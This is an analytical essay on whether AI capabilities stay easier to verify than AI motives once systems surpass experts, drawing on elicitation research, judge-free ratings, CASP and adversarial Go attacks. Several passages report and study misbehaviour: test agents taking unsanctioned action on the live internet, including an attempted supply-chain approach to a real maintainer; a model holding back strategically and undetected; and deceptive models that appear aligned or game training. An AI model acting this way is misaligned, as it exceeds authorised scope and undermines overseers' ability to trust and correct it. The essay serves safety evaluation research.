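# Does Verifying AI Capabilities Stay Easier Than Verifying Motives Once Systems Surpass Human Experts?

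## What it means to verify a capability, and why motives have been harder

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do and how they are likely to behave. Developers test models before release, government institutes and specialist firms run their own tests, and the large AI companies tie their safety policies to the results. Some tests concern capability, meaning what a system can do when it is trying and has good prompts and the right equipment. Others concern motivation, meaning what a system aims at, or tends to do, when it has a choice. Evaluators have so far found capabilities easier to verify than motivations, a difference called the verification advantage. Part of this advantage came from evaluators' ability to recognise good work, which is in doubt when systems outperform them.

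### Capability and motivation

Software security provides a simple example. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owners never intended, such as give a stranger control of the machine. To test whether a model can write one, an evaluator can set up a copy of a flawed server, give the model the tools a human attacker would have, ask for an exploit and run the result. If she ends up in control of the server, the model can write at least that sort of exploit. But this test doesn't show whether the model would attack a server without being asked.

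Evaluators have tested both what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do and what it does unasked. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, shows that the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. It averaged 100% on these tasks, against 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that in simulations Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that go through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding doesn't explain why the model does so.

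Evaluators can have a full record of what an AI agent did and still not know why. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to the institute's technical paper, excerpted on Simon Willison's weblog. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19, wrote that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted supply-chain attack. AISI could not tell how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. An agent that knew this and went ahead could leave much the same record as one that believed the whole internet was part of the exercise.

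Researchers often speak of propensities where this report speaks of motivation. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Motivation includes both these tendencies and the aims behind them. Evaluators can count instances of a tendency, but they have to infer an aim.

Harding and Sharadin, whose account appears in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), hold that a model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this view, a refusal or a failure caused by a clumsy prompt does not count against the ability. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out a system's best performance. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation done well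 keeps evaluators from underestimating what a model can do.

### One success against a clean record

To show that a system can do something, an evaluator needs to find only one set of conditions in which it does it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task conclusively establishes the capability. This is slightly too strong, because a lucky guess can also complete a task. A model that picks at random among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, though it has only about one chance in a million of getting ten such questions right in a row. A model is very unlikely to produce a working exploit by chance, so a single success at that task is close to proof.

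Good behaviour, by contrast, has several possible explanations. A model that leaves a tempting target alone may have no inclination to attack it, may have recognised the test, or may have an inclination that only shows in some situation the evaluator did not build. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about honeypots, test situations in which a system could apparently do harm unnoticed. They argue that a honeypot can expose a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions, but can never provide robust evidence that a system is aligned. OpenAI conceded something similar about its own alignment tests. Six days after release, it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

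This comparison makes capability testing look easier than it is, though. A single instance is enough to show that a system can do something, while the claim that it never would covers every possible situation. The fair counterpart to that claim is that the system cannot do it, which is also hard to establish.

Claims about capability are usually stated as lower or upper bounds. A lower bound shows that a system can do at least this much, and an upper bound shows that it can do no more than this. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, and their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a standard set of security tasks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that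 supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The score rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Both results were valid lower bounds, but the 5% score would have been too low by a factor of twenty as an upper bound.

One case does not show that upper bounds are always out of reach, and a hundredfold effort at elicitation that turns up nothing is surely some evidence that the capability is absent. But nobody has a principled way to decide when to stop searching. ARC Evals (2024), the evaluation group now known as METR, warned that it is "hard to upper-bound what might be possible with clever prompting and tooling". How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worry is human misuse, evaluators only have to find the abilities human attackers could elicit, a demanding but finite task. A system that acts on its own, however, might use abilities that no evaluator found.

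Safety policies most need upper bounds on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach. A lower bound is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but showing that it remains below one requires an upper bound. Irregular's report contains a result of each kind. Astra's perfect score on exploitation tasks is solid evidence of what it can do, but its lack of success against fully hardened targets shows only what Irregular's testers managed to elicit, and Astra may be capable of more.

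So the advantage was always strongest for lower bounds. If it extends further than that, it needs an argument of its own.

### Hubinger's argument

In March 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger warned in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that behavioural tests will not suffice for alignment, because checking a model for deception means going up against a capable adversary that is trying to evade detection. He worried less about using such tests for capabilities. In a footnote, he argued that a deceptive model would find it "quite tricky" to hide an ability once its developers had explicitly trained it on the task, but "quite easy" to appear aligned.

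Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow task, can bring out an ability that a model is hiding. Training computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and adjusts the model's internal weights to lower it. If a model can write exploits but holds back, developers can fine-tune it on exploit-writing. Every failure then produces a high loss, and each adjustment pushes the model towards success until it shows the ability. To resist, the model would have to influence how training changes its own weights, which researchers call gradient hacking and which Hubinger thought would take considerable sophistication. This method doesn't work on a model that behaves well only because it expects to gain from doing so. Such a model does as well on every example as a sincere one would, so its loss is already low and training has no error to correct.

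A model could plausibly underperform on purpose without such training, since OpenAI reported that Astra could strategically hold back undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

If Hubinger is right, evaluators can show that a model cannot do something more reliably than they can show that it never would, because they can train it hard for the ability and see whether it appears. But this argument assumes, as the commenters partly noticed, that there is a ground truth to train against, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on what any judge believes. Alignment has no comparable measure, and a capability beyond human reach may not have one either.

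Barnett and Thiergart object to relying on fine-tuning to elicit capabilities. They accept that it may work where people can supply the training data, such as known security flaws, but an AI system might discover kinds of flaw that humans have never identified, and developers cannot train on examples they do not have. This objection holds for training on examples but is weaker against reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts and so only have to recognise a success. They can check whether a new type of exploit opens the server, and reward it without understanding it, though the model must succeed occasionally for there to be anything to reward. Security is thus a poor example for Barnett and Thiergart's point, and a task whose results only an expert can score would be a better one.

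### Three kinds of check

Everything therefore turns on how evaluators decide that a piece of work is good.

An outcome check tests a capability by its results in the world, such as whether an exploit runs, a program wins its game, or a weather forecast proves correct. A formal check uses a program that applies fixed rules. The leading example is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts or rejects a mathematical argument once someone has formalised it, meaning rewritten its statement and proof as code. In an expert-judgment check, qualified people read the work and judge it. Most professional work falls into this last category, including legal advice, research plans, and diagnoses of why a company is losing customers.

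Only expert judgment depends directly on the judge's skill at the task. Someone can run an exploit against a test server without being able to write one. But a reviewer assessing a research plan has to recognize its flaws, and if the plan is better than any she could devise, she may mistake a strength for an error or miss an error she doesn't understand. To help such reviewers, researchers have proposed AI evaluators, which are models that grade or check another model's work. These are part of scalable oversight, a broader family of methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, usually with AI assistance.

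In practice, assessments mix these kinds of check. Testing an exploit shows whether it works, but how much damage it would do against a real company's defences is mostly a matter of expert opinion. Outcome checks also cover only the outcomes somebody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a score on standardised security questions predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but that real attacks do not come from any such set.

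### Correct, and the system's own work

Verifying a capability requires separate evidence that the output is correct and that the system produced it without hidden help. A working exploit, for example, shows little about what a model can do if the model had seen the same code in its training data, a person steered it past each dead end, or it found a published solution online.

A capability is what a system can do when properly equipped, so tools are legitimate as long as the evaluator declares them rather than hiding them. GPT-4 Turbo's 100% on buffer overflows is a valid result for GPT-4 Turbo with Project Naptime's scaffolding, but the claim would be false if the evaluator did not disclose the scaffolding.

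Correctness and independence need not both become harder to verify as systems improve. Correctness may be hard to judge when the work exceeds the judges' expertise. Independence is largely a question of what happened, which investigators can study through logs, training data and repeated runs. Superhuman work makes independence easier to verify in one respect, because if no human had solved the problem, there was no finished solution to leak.

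### Superhuman at a stated task

Superhuman here means clearly better than the best human experts at a stated task, not at everything. Even ability at a single task can be hard to define. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagined a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur, and asked whether it would count as good at chess. Real systems also have uneven abilities. In Irregular's results, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on evasion, barely above Sol's 51%. Two skills within one profession can therefore be at very different levels, and checking them will become difficult at different times.

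Perfect scores bring a problem of their own. Every test has a ceiling, the point at which it can no longer tell a good performer from a better one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out the model from psychological testing that makes the reason clear. The probability of success on an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

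Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. Suppose that a is 1, that every item has difficulty 0, and that two systems have abilities of 5 and 8. Their chances of answering each item correctly are about 99.3% and 99.97%. On a hundred questions the weaker system gets a perfect score about half the time and the stronger one nearly always, so a single sitting will often show no difference between them. Yet the 3-point gap in their abilities is as large as the gap between a system that gets half the items right and one that gets 95% right. Separating the two systems more reliably requires harder questions, which someone has to be able to write and mark.

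### Two ways the advantage could end

The verification advantage is the difference between two difficulties, so it could disappear because capability checks get worse, motive checks get better, or both. Motive checks have improved somewhat. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted the formula above to tendencies such as risk aversion, where both too much and too little cause failure. They multiplied two such curves so that success peaks within a middle range. The tendencies they estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. However, they had induced those tendencies deliberately, and a system with something to conceal would be much harder to test, so it is too early to say that motives are becoming easy to verify.

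Growing ability could itself make capabilities harder to verify. When a system is clearly better than the best experts at a stated task, can anyone still establish that its work is correct and its own, or estimate an upper bound on what else it could do?

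## The view that the advantage ends when systems outgrow their judges

Some researchers expect evaluators to lose the verification advantage in many fields once AI systems become superhuman there. Their concern is with expert-judgment checks, and in its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. In many fields, the only evidence that a piece of work is good is that qualified people judge it to be good.
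2. People recognise good work reliably up to about their own level. When a system's work is better than the best expert's, experts cannot reliably tell an improvement from a mistake.
3. So once a system is superhuman in one of these fields, expert marks no longer show how capable it is.
4. Evaluators already lack good evidence about motives, because a system that means well and a system that is pretending can behave alike.
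5. In these fields, therefore, capability claims become as hard to verify as motive claims, and the verification advantage is gone.

The argument doesn't apply to chess, software exploits or other tasks that an outcome check or a formal check can settle, but it may still cover a great deal of work. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* points out that many of the abilities people care about are more like persuasion than chess, and that a remote worker needs soft skills that are hard to measure. Such abilities can also be uneven. A system might be better than any human at persuading people to donate five dollars but worse than humans at persuading them to join a monastery.

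In Asterisk's interview *Intelligence Testing*, an evaluator of AI models agrees, with some qualification, that models already outperform a random sample of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Evaluators could replace those workers as judges with more careful and better qualified people, but they will have no better judges once systems surpass the best specialists.

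### Grandmasters as graders

The argument draws heavily on Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, in which he imagines testing chess programs in 1970. The best program of the day, Mac Hack VI, won some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. An evaluator could have asked grandmasters to grade its moves, and checked whether it found the best move or at least avoided blunders. Manheim thinks this method would have ranked programs correctly for decades but stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the winning ones. A decade later, every engine was better than the best humans, and human grades would have been meaningless.

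Chess engines never had to be graded by human experts, because they can play one another. This makes chess a useful example, since graders' judgments can be checked against the results of games. A field without contests has no comparable check, and its graders would notice no change. If grandmasters alone had graded the engines, a grandmaster in 1999 would have marked down a strange move as confidently as in 1970, and the engines would have seemed to stop improving.

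The judges' grades could be badly misleading. Suppose the judges choose between two moves in each position and are right 90% of the time. A program that is always right agrees with them 90% of the time. A program that copies their choice in a random 90% of positions and makes the opposite choice in the rest also agrees with them 90% of the time, but it is right in only 82% of positions. A program that always copies the judges gets a perfect grade, even though it is right only 90% of the time.

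Manheim expects exceptions in fields such as mathematics, where people will know when AI becomes superhuman because they can check proofs. But even fields with good outcome data can leave a system's full ability untested. He considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, based on their accident rates, but notes that they keep to the speed limit. Nobody knows whether they would still be safer than human drivers if they went much faster.

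Judges can also improve. In a separate note, Manheim observes that people can mostly follow the games of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. He is unsure whether move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, is beyond human understanding or belongs to a style that players can learn. If they can learn it, experts' ability to recognize good play lags behind the system but later catches up. But Go players had a strong reason to study the move because AlphaGo won the game. Lawyers would have no such reason to study a superhuman legal strategy that their firm had turned down.

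### A thousand scans

Manheim's next example is medical diagnosis, illustrated here with made-up figures. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 1,000 scans show cancer. A panel of experts labels 50 scans as cancer, all correctly, and misses the other ten. An AI system flags all 60 and nothing else.

The hospital has only the panel's labels to score the AI against. By those labels, the AI has found all 50 cancers and raised ten false alarms, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 50 out of 60, or 83%. Its true precision is 100%, because the ten supposed false alarms are cancers the panel missed. The hospital has mistaken the share of cancers that the panel found, 83%, for the AI's precision.

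Two worse systems would do at least as well on this test:

| System | Precision against the panel's labels | Cancers found (of 60) | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 60 cancers | 83% | 60 | 0 |
| Flags the panel's 50 and ten healthy patients | 83% | 50 | 10 |
| Copies the panel | 100% | 50 | 0 |

Later diagnoses can correct the score. If the ten patients whom only the AI flagged develop cancer that doctors can see a year later, the AI was right. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check, and hospitals do have little reason to recall patients whom their experts have cleared. But checking would only require someone to keep the list of apparent false alarms and compare it with later medical records. Some correct flags would still count as errors, because some tumours grow too slowly for anyone to find them later. Even so, the scoring problem is mostly one of delay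 and poor record-keeping, so it supports the argument less than it first seems to.

An AI can learn from experts and then beat them, and Cunningham (2023) gives several reasons why in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. One is that human judgments are noisy. A tired radiologist may miss a tumour that she would have caught in the morning, while a model trained on thousands of readings can learn the usual verdict without her occasional mistakes. Cunningham also considers tacit knowledge. People may answer each case correctly without being able to state the rule behind their answers, and a model that learns the rule can apply it to questions that they would get wrong.

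How the AI learned its skill affects whether the hospital can verify it. If the panel missed the ten tumours through inattention, a second look might be enough. If all radiologists share a blind spot, the AI could hardly have learned to avoid it from their labels. It would probably have learned from patients' later histories, and the hospital can test it on similar histories.

### A treatment nobody will try

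Unlike a diagnosis, which proves right or wrong whatever the doctors think of it, a treatment produces a result only if somebody gives it. Manheim's hardest case is an AI that correctly recommends a drug that doctors believe is unsafe for the patient. The doctors reasonably refuse, since they cannot tell excellent advice of this kind from dangerous advice. The patient gets the standard treatment, and nobody finds out how she would have done on the other drug.

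Outcome data on the AI's advice would then come only from cases where the doctors agreed with it. Suppose the AI advises on 1,000 patients and agrees with the doctors about 900 of them. The hospital records how those 900 fare, but the results cannot show whether the AI is better than the doctors, because both recommended the same thing. Any advantage it has lies in the other 100 cases, where nobody followed its advice.

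But people can reverse a refusal. Hospitals run trials of treatments that many doctors doubt if there is some reason to think they might work. The AI might supply that reason, such as a proposed mechanism that pharmacologists can test in the laboratory. A government's response to a one-off crisis is probably a better example than medicine, because nobody can rerun the crisis.

The doctors might also trust the AI more in a high-risk case if its earlier disputed recommendations turned out well in low-risk ones. But this assumes that skill in checked cases carries over to unchecked ones.

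### Answers that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), examines that assumption, starting from a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check a prediction by listening to her. The model may also have learned in detail what she is thinking, because that helps it predict her words, but nobody can check a claim about her thoughts.

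Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly would also get it right. He calls this second route transfer and thinks it unreliable. A model that learns to predict the next day may also predict the next month, but it is unlikely to start describing a person's thoughts in terms that people understand.

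His main worry is about training. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers where they can check them, and for plausible, consistent answers where they can't. A model that honestly reports what it knows will do well, but so will one that works out which answer will most please its trainers, because on the checkable questions that answer is the true one. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainers, the second model will do better.

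This partly supports the view that the advantage ends. It explains why a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence about the rest, so evaluators cannot assume that a system that produces superb exploits also gives superb legal advice. But Christiano is discussing how to get a model to reveal what it knows, which is different from measuring how well it performs. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the difference with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. They may learn no physics from it, but they have excellent evidence that it can predict where the planets will be.

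Another of Christiano's examples, which bears more directly on capability, is a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on numbers that are easy to measure. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill, and its software would become impossible to maintain. An evaluator who graded an AI manager on the same numbers could give top marks to a manager that was ruining the company. This is the opposite of the panel's error in the scan example, which was to underrate a good system.

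### Is checking easier than doing?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that people are good judges even of ordinary human work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that deep research into almost anything in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, would turn up flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He thinks he missed them when buying because he did not know what to look for, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

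If this is right, evaluators had less of an advantage than they supposed in fields that rely on human judgment, even before any system became superhuman. But Wentworth compares a buyer with a manufacturer, and a refrigerator engineer would spot many of the flaws he missed. His example supports the argument by analogy, because the best engineer might miss flaws in a superhuman designer's work just as Wentworth missed flaws in an engineer's.

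The discussion beneath his essay includes a case in which even knowing the outcome helps little. A hundred workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is faulty. The product fails, and one worker wants to know whether she did her job properly. If each worker makes a faulty part 1% of the time, the product will fail about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that her part was faulty only from 1% to about 1.6%. Evaluators face the same difficulty when an AI contributes one part of a large project.

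Computer scientists have proved that checking is not always easier than doing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. This result has little bearing on evaluation, because a judge can reject any program she can't follow and ask for a simpler one. That rule is sensible for using an AI's work but poor for measuring its ability, because the rejected work may include work too advanced for her to follow.

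Christiano disagrees with Wentworth about how common such difficulties are. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he appeals to practical experience in research and development, where he finds verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". This is compatible with his essay on inaccessible information, since he can believe that people can check most research and still worry about the rest.

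Even if Christiano is right that checking work is easier than devising it, evaluators could still be unable to check some of it. If a plan took a thousand experts a year to devise and one hundredth of that effort to check, checking it would still occupy ten experts for a year. If the plan also depended on ideas that no expert has, extra time might not be enough. People who hold that the advantage ends need only show that some important work is too hard for any available judge to check.

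### Can a system become good at what nobody can check?

Such work may be rare, because developers who use reinforcement learning struggle to train a skill if they cannot recognise success. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei describes tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, and expects AI to become much smarter at tasks that people can verify. If so, superhuman ability will mostly appear in fields where people can check the results well.

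Manheim answers that systems generalise, so a model that becomes very strong in fields where its answers can be checked may also become superhuman in a neighbouring field where they can't. Cunningham makes a similar argument, that a model that only imitates experts can come to outperform them without anyone having checked its answers against the truth.

Wei's point is good evidence about where the largest gains will come first. It is weaker evidence that systems will stay below expert level in other fields, since a system only has to be somewhat better than the panel for the panel's marks to be unreliable. Nobody has shown how far skill spreads from checkable fields to the others, and this will be difficult to find out because skill in the others is hard to check.

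### Unrecognised skill and hidden aims

Capabilities may still be easier to verify than motives even if experts stop recognising good work. The AI in the scan example openly flagged ten extra patients, and its flags stayed on file until someone could judge them. A well-behaved system with a hidden aim may leave no record that would help a better judge detect that aim.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise by multiplying the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a deceptive system would pass every test with the same probability as a sincere one, the ratio is 1, and no number of passed tests changes the odds. For the ten extra flags, the ratio is enormous. A highly skilled system would be likely to pick out the ten patients who went on to develop cancer, while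 a system that picked ten at random from the 950 whom the panel had cleared would have less than one chance in a billion billion of choosing the same ten. The panel had no way of knowing this ratio on the day.

A hidden aim makes a system look better than it is, and an unrecognised skill makes it look weaker. But both errors are reassuring to a developer who must decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and either could leave a dangerous system with safeguards that are too weak.

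In both failures, a judge's belief has replaced ground truth. Hubinger trusted capability tests because developers can train a model hard for an ability and see whether it appears. If the hospital trained its AI on the panel's labels, each of the ten correct flags would count as an error. Training would push the model to stop making them, and the hospital would record this as an improvement.

Motives and capabilities are hardest to separate when no outcome ever shows whether a system's work was good. Christiano argues that developers who keep training systems to do things that look impressive will select against any system that holds back, so he doubts that systems will hide great abilities for long. But work that experts cannot judge can look impressive without being good, so a system that aims to impress may get higher marks than one that aims to be right. To know whether high marks reflect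 skill, evaluators would have to know which aim the system has, which is a question about its motives.

So the comparison with motives holds for fewer cases than the numbered argument covers. It holds for work that is beyond the experts' abilities, that only experts can judge, and whose results never arrive or arrive too late to matter. Advice that everyone refuses to try meets all three conditions, but the thousand scans do not.

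## The view that results can be checked by people who could not produce them

People who expect capabilities to stay easier to verify than motives argue that we can often observe the effects of a skilled performance without understanding how the performer produced them. Somebody who has never learned chess can read the result of a game, and somebody who can't forecast tomorrow's weather can see tomorrow whether a forecast was right. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a system has surpassed its judges, because they only have to record what happened. The argument doesn't cover work that only experts can judge and that never produces an observable result, but such work may be a small share of what people ask of AI systems.

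### Ratings without judges

Chess federations rank players with a system devised by Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. Elo thought that nobody could look at a sequence of moves and derive a number for the player's skill, so he inferred skill from wins, draws and losses alone. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and a draw counts as half a point, A's expected score per game is

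E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, the denominator is 2, and each player expects half the points. When A leads by 400, the exponent is −1, the denominator is 1.1, and A expects about 91% of the points. When A leads by 200, A expects 76%.

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is A's actual score, E_A is the score the formula predicts, and K limits the size of the change. With K at 10, the value for top players, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too low will score more than predicted, and the rating will rise until the predicted and actual scores match.

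The same arithmetic can rank players whom no human can judge. Suppose one chess engine scores 91% against the world champion, and a second engine scores 91% against the first. Each result implies a lead of 400 rating points, so the second engine would be rated 800 points above the champion and predicted to score 99% against him. This prediction doesn't require anyone to explain the engines' moves, or the champion to play the second engine.

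The formula is the same curve used in psychological testing, with an opponent in place of a test question. This largely removes the ceiling problem, because the strongest engines can serve as hard questions for one another. But no finite lead predicts a score of 100%, so a thousand straight wins show only that the lead is probably above 1,000 points. A good ranking therefore needs opponents of every strength in between. Adding up the gaps between these opponents also assumes that a player who beats a strong opponent will beat weaker ones too, and this assumption has failed badly in Go.

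### Predictions made before anyone knows the answer

A game produces its own result, but in science somebody has to measure the answer, and an evaluator has to make sure the predictor hasn't already seen it.

Biologists have checked results this way since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that tests methods for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Laboratories that have determined a structure by experiment tell the organisers before they publish it. The organisers release only the sequence, and competing groups submit their predictions. Independent assessors then score the predictions blind against the experimental structures. The best-known score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of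 the predicted chain lies close to its measured position. This procedure shows whether a prediction is correct and, because the structure is kept secret, that nobody copied it.

The assessors don't need to be able to predict a structure themselves. In 2018, according to CASP, the contestants got the folds of most proteins right for the first time. Two years later AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, raised the median score for single proteins above 90. In the 2024 round, Yuan and colleagues found no protein whose overall fold the field had got wrong. The contest also recorded failures that year. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that for RNA, a different kind of molecule, deep learning was no better than older methods, and that almost all predictions were poor when there was no related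 structure to work from.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found that scores for single proteins had stopped rising, which they attributed to errors in the experiments. The hospital in the thousand-scan example had the same problem when its AI became more accurate than its labels. The biologists could address it because they had kept their raw data. For three targets, an assessor compared how well the predicted and published structures fitted the original microscope maps, and could then advise the laboratories on improving their own structures. An AI system's predictions can be used to correct experts' answers in this way as long as there is evidence independent of both.

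Google DeepMind now helps to pay for CASP, because the US National Institutes of Health did not renew the contest's grant in 2025. This raises fewer doubts about the grades than a developer paying a panel of experts to grade its own product would, since anyone who has the coordinates can recalculate the score. The contest has also kept to its calendar, with predictions for the current round closed by 11 September and results scheduled for the day before its conference on 30 November (CASP, 2026).

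Weather forecasters face a test like this every day. A service says that there is an 80% chance of rain in a certain town tomorrow, and a rain gauge settles the matter. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and averages the squares over many forecasts. If it rains, the 80% forecast costs 0.04, and if it stays dry it costs 0.64. Low scores are better. Suppose that the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster says p. The expected cost is then

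(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by stating the true chance. Christiano worried that a system might learn to give whichever answer its trainers would like. Under this rule, such a system would lose points whenever its trainers' expectations were wrong, provided that someone measures the outcome.

Weather is an unusually favourable case because forecasts can be checked against measurements such as rainfall, and forecasters make new ones every day. Plenty of professional work has outcomes that can't be measured, or can't be measured for twenty years.

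### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Suppose a haulage firm wants a round trip of less than 2,000 kilometres through 50 towns. There are about 3 × 10^62 possible routes, too many to try, but a clerk can check a proposed route by adding up its 50 distances.

Computer scientists put yes-or-no problems of this kind in a class called NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as the route, that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has proved that any of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but most computer scientists believe that many are. Such problems fit the view well, because an AI system could find routes that no human planner would find, by a method that no human could follow, and the clerk could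 still check them. A mathematical proof written in a form that a proof checker accepts is also a certificate.

This class guarantees a short proof only when the answer is yes. A route under 2,000 kilometres proves that one exists, but if there is none, there may be no short way to show it. So the clerk can confirm that a route is 1,950 kilometres long but usually can't confirm that it is the shortest possible. This is less of a problem for measuring capability, because a system that finds a route of 1,900 kilometres has beaten one that found 1,950, whether or not anybody knows the shortest route.

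Many important problems are not of this kind. There is no known short proof that a complicated chess position is a win for White, because White needs an answer to every reply Black could make. A plan to reorganise a company is hard to check for the same reason, and staff, unlike chess pieces, don't follow known rules. Wei expects AI to improve fastest where checking is easy, which implies that the systems will be strongest on problems like the haulage firm's, but that wouldn't make other problems easier to check.

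### No scoreboard for motives

People who hold this view say that nobody has a comparable way to check motives. Winning a match does not show that a model means well, and an observation the next morning does not settle what the model was aiming at. There is also no certificate of good intentions that a clerk could check.

The contrast is fair for aims but too strong for tendencies. An evaluator who has watched a model take unsanctioned action in 15% of test runs could predict the rate for the next hundred runs, and others could score her prediction the way meteorologists score forecasts. But that score can't show how the model would behave in a situation unlike the tests, which is usually the worry about motives.

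Motives can also distort measures of skill, but mostly downward. A chess player can lose on purpose, but wanting to win won't keep her rating above her real strength for long.

### What the match results missed in Go

The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, and Go players, including many professionals, have used it since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and was trained only on the attacker's own moves, so it learned to exploit this one opponent rather than to play Go well. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

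The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, meaning without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

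This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions before each move, a level well above the best humans. By Elo's formula, that is a lead of about 620 points, which would make the attacker by far the strongest Go player in the world, yet it loses to amateurs. No set of ratings can fit these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

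Humans can also use the trick. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Within months the old attacker hardly won a game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network underneath, in case the old design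 was to blame. Attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| None (2022 version) | 72% | 10 million |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 47% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
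| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

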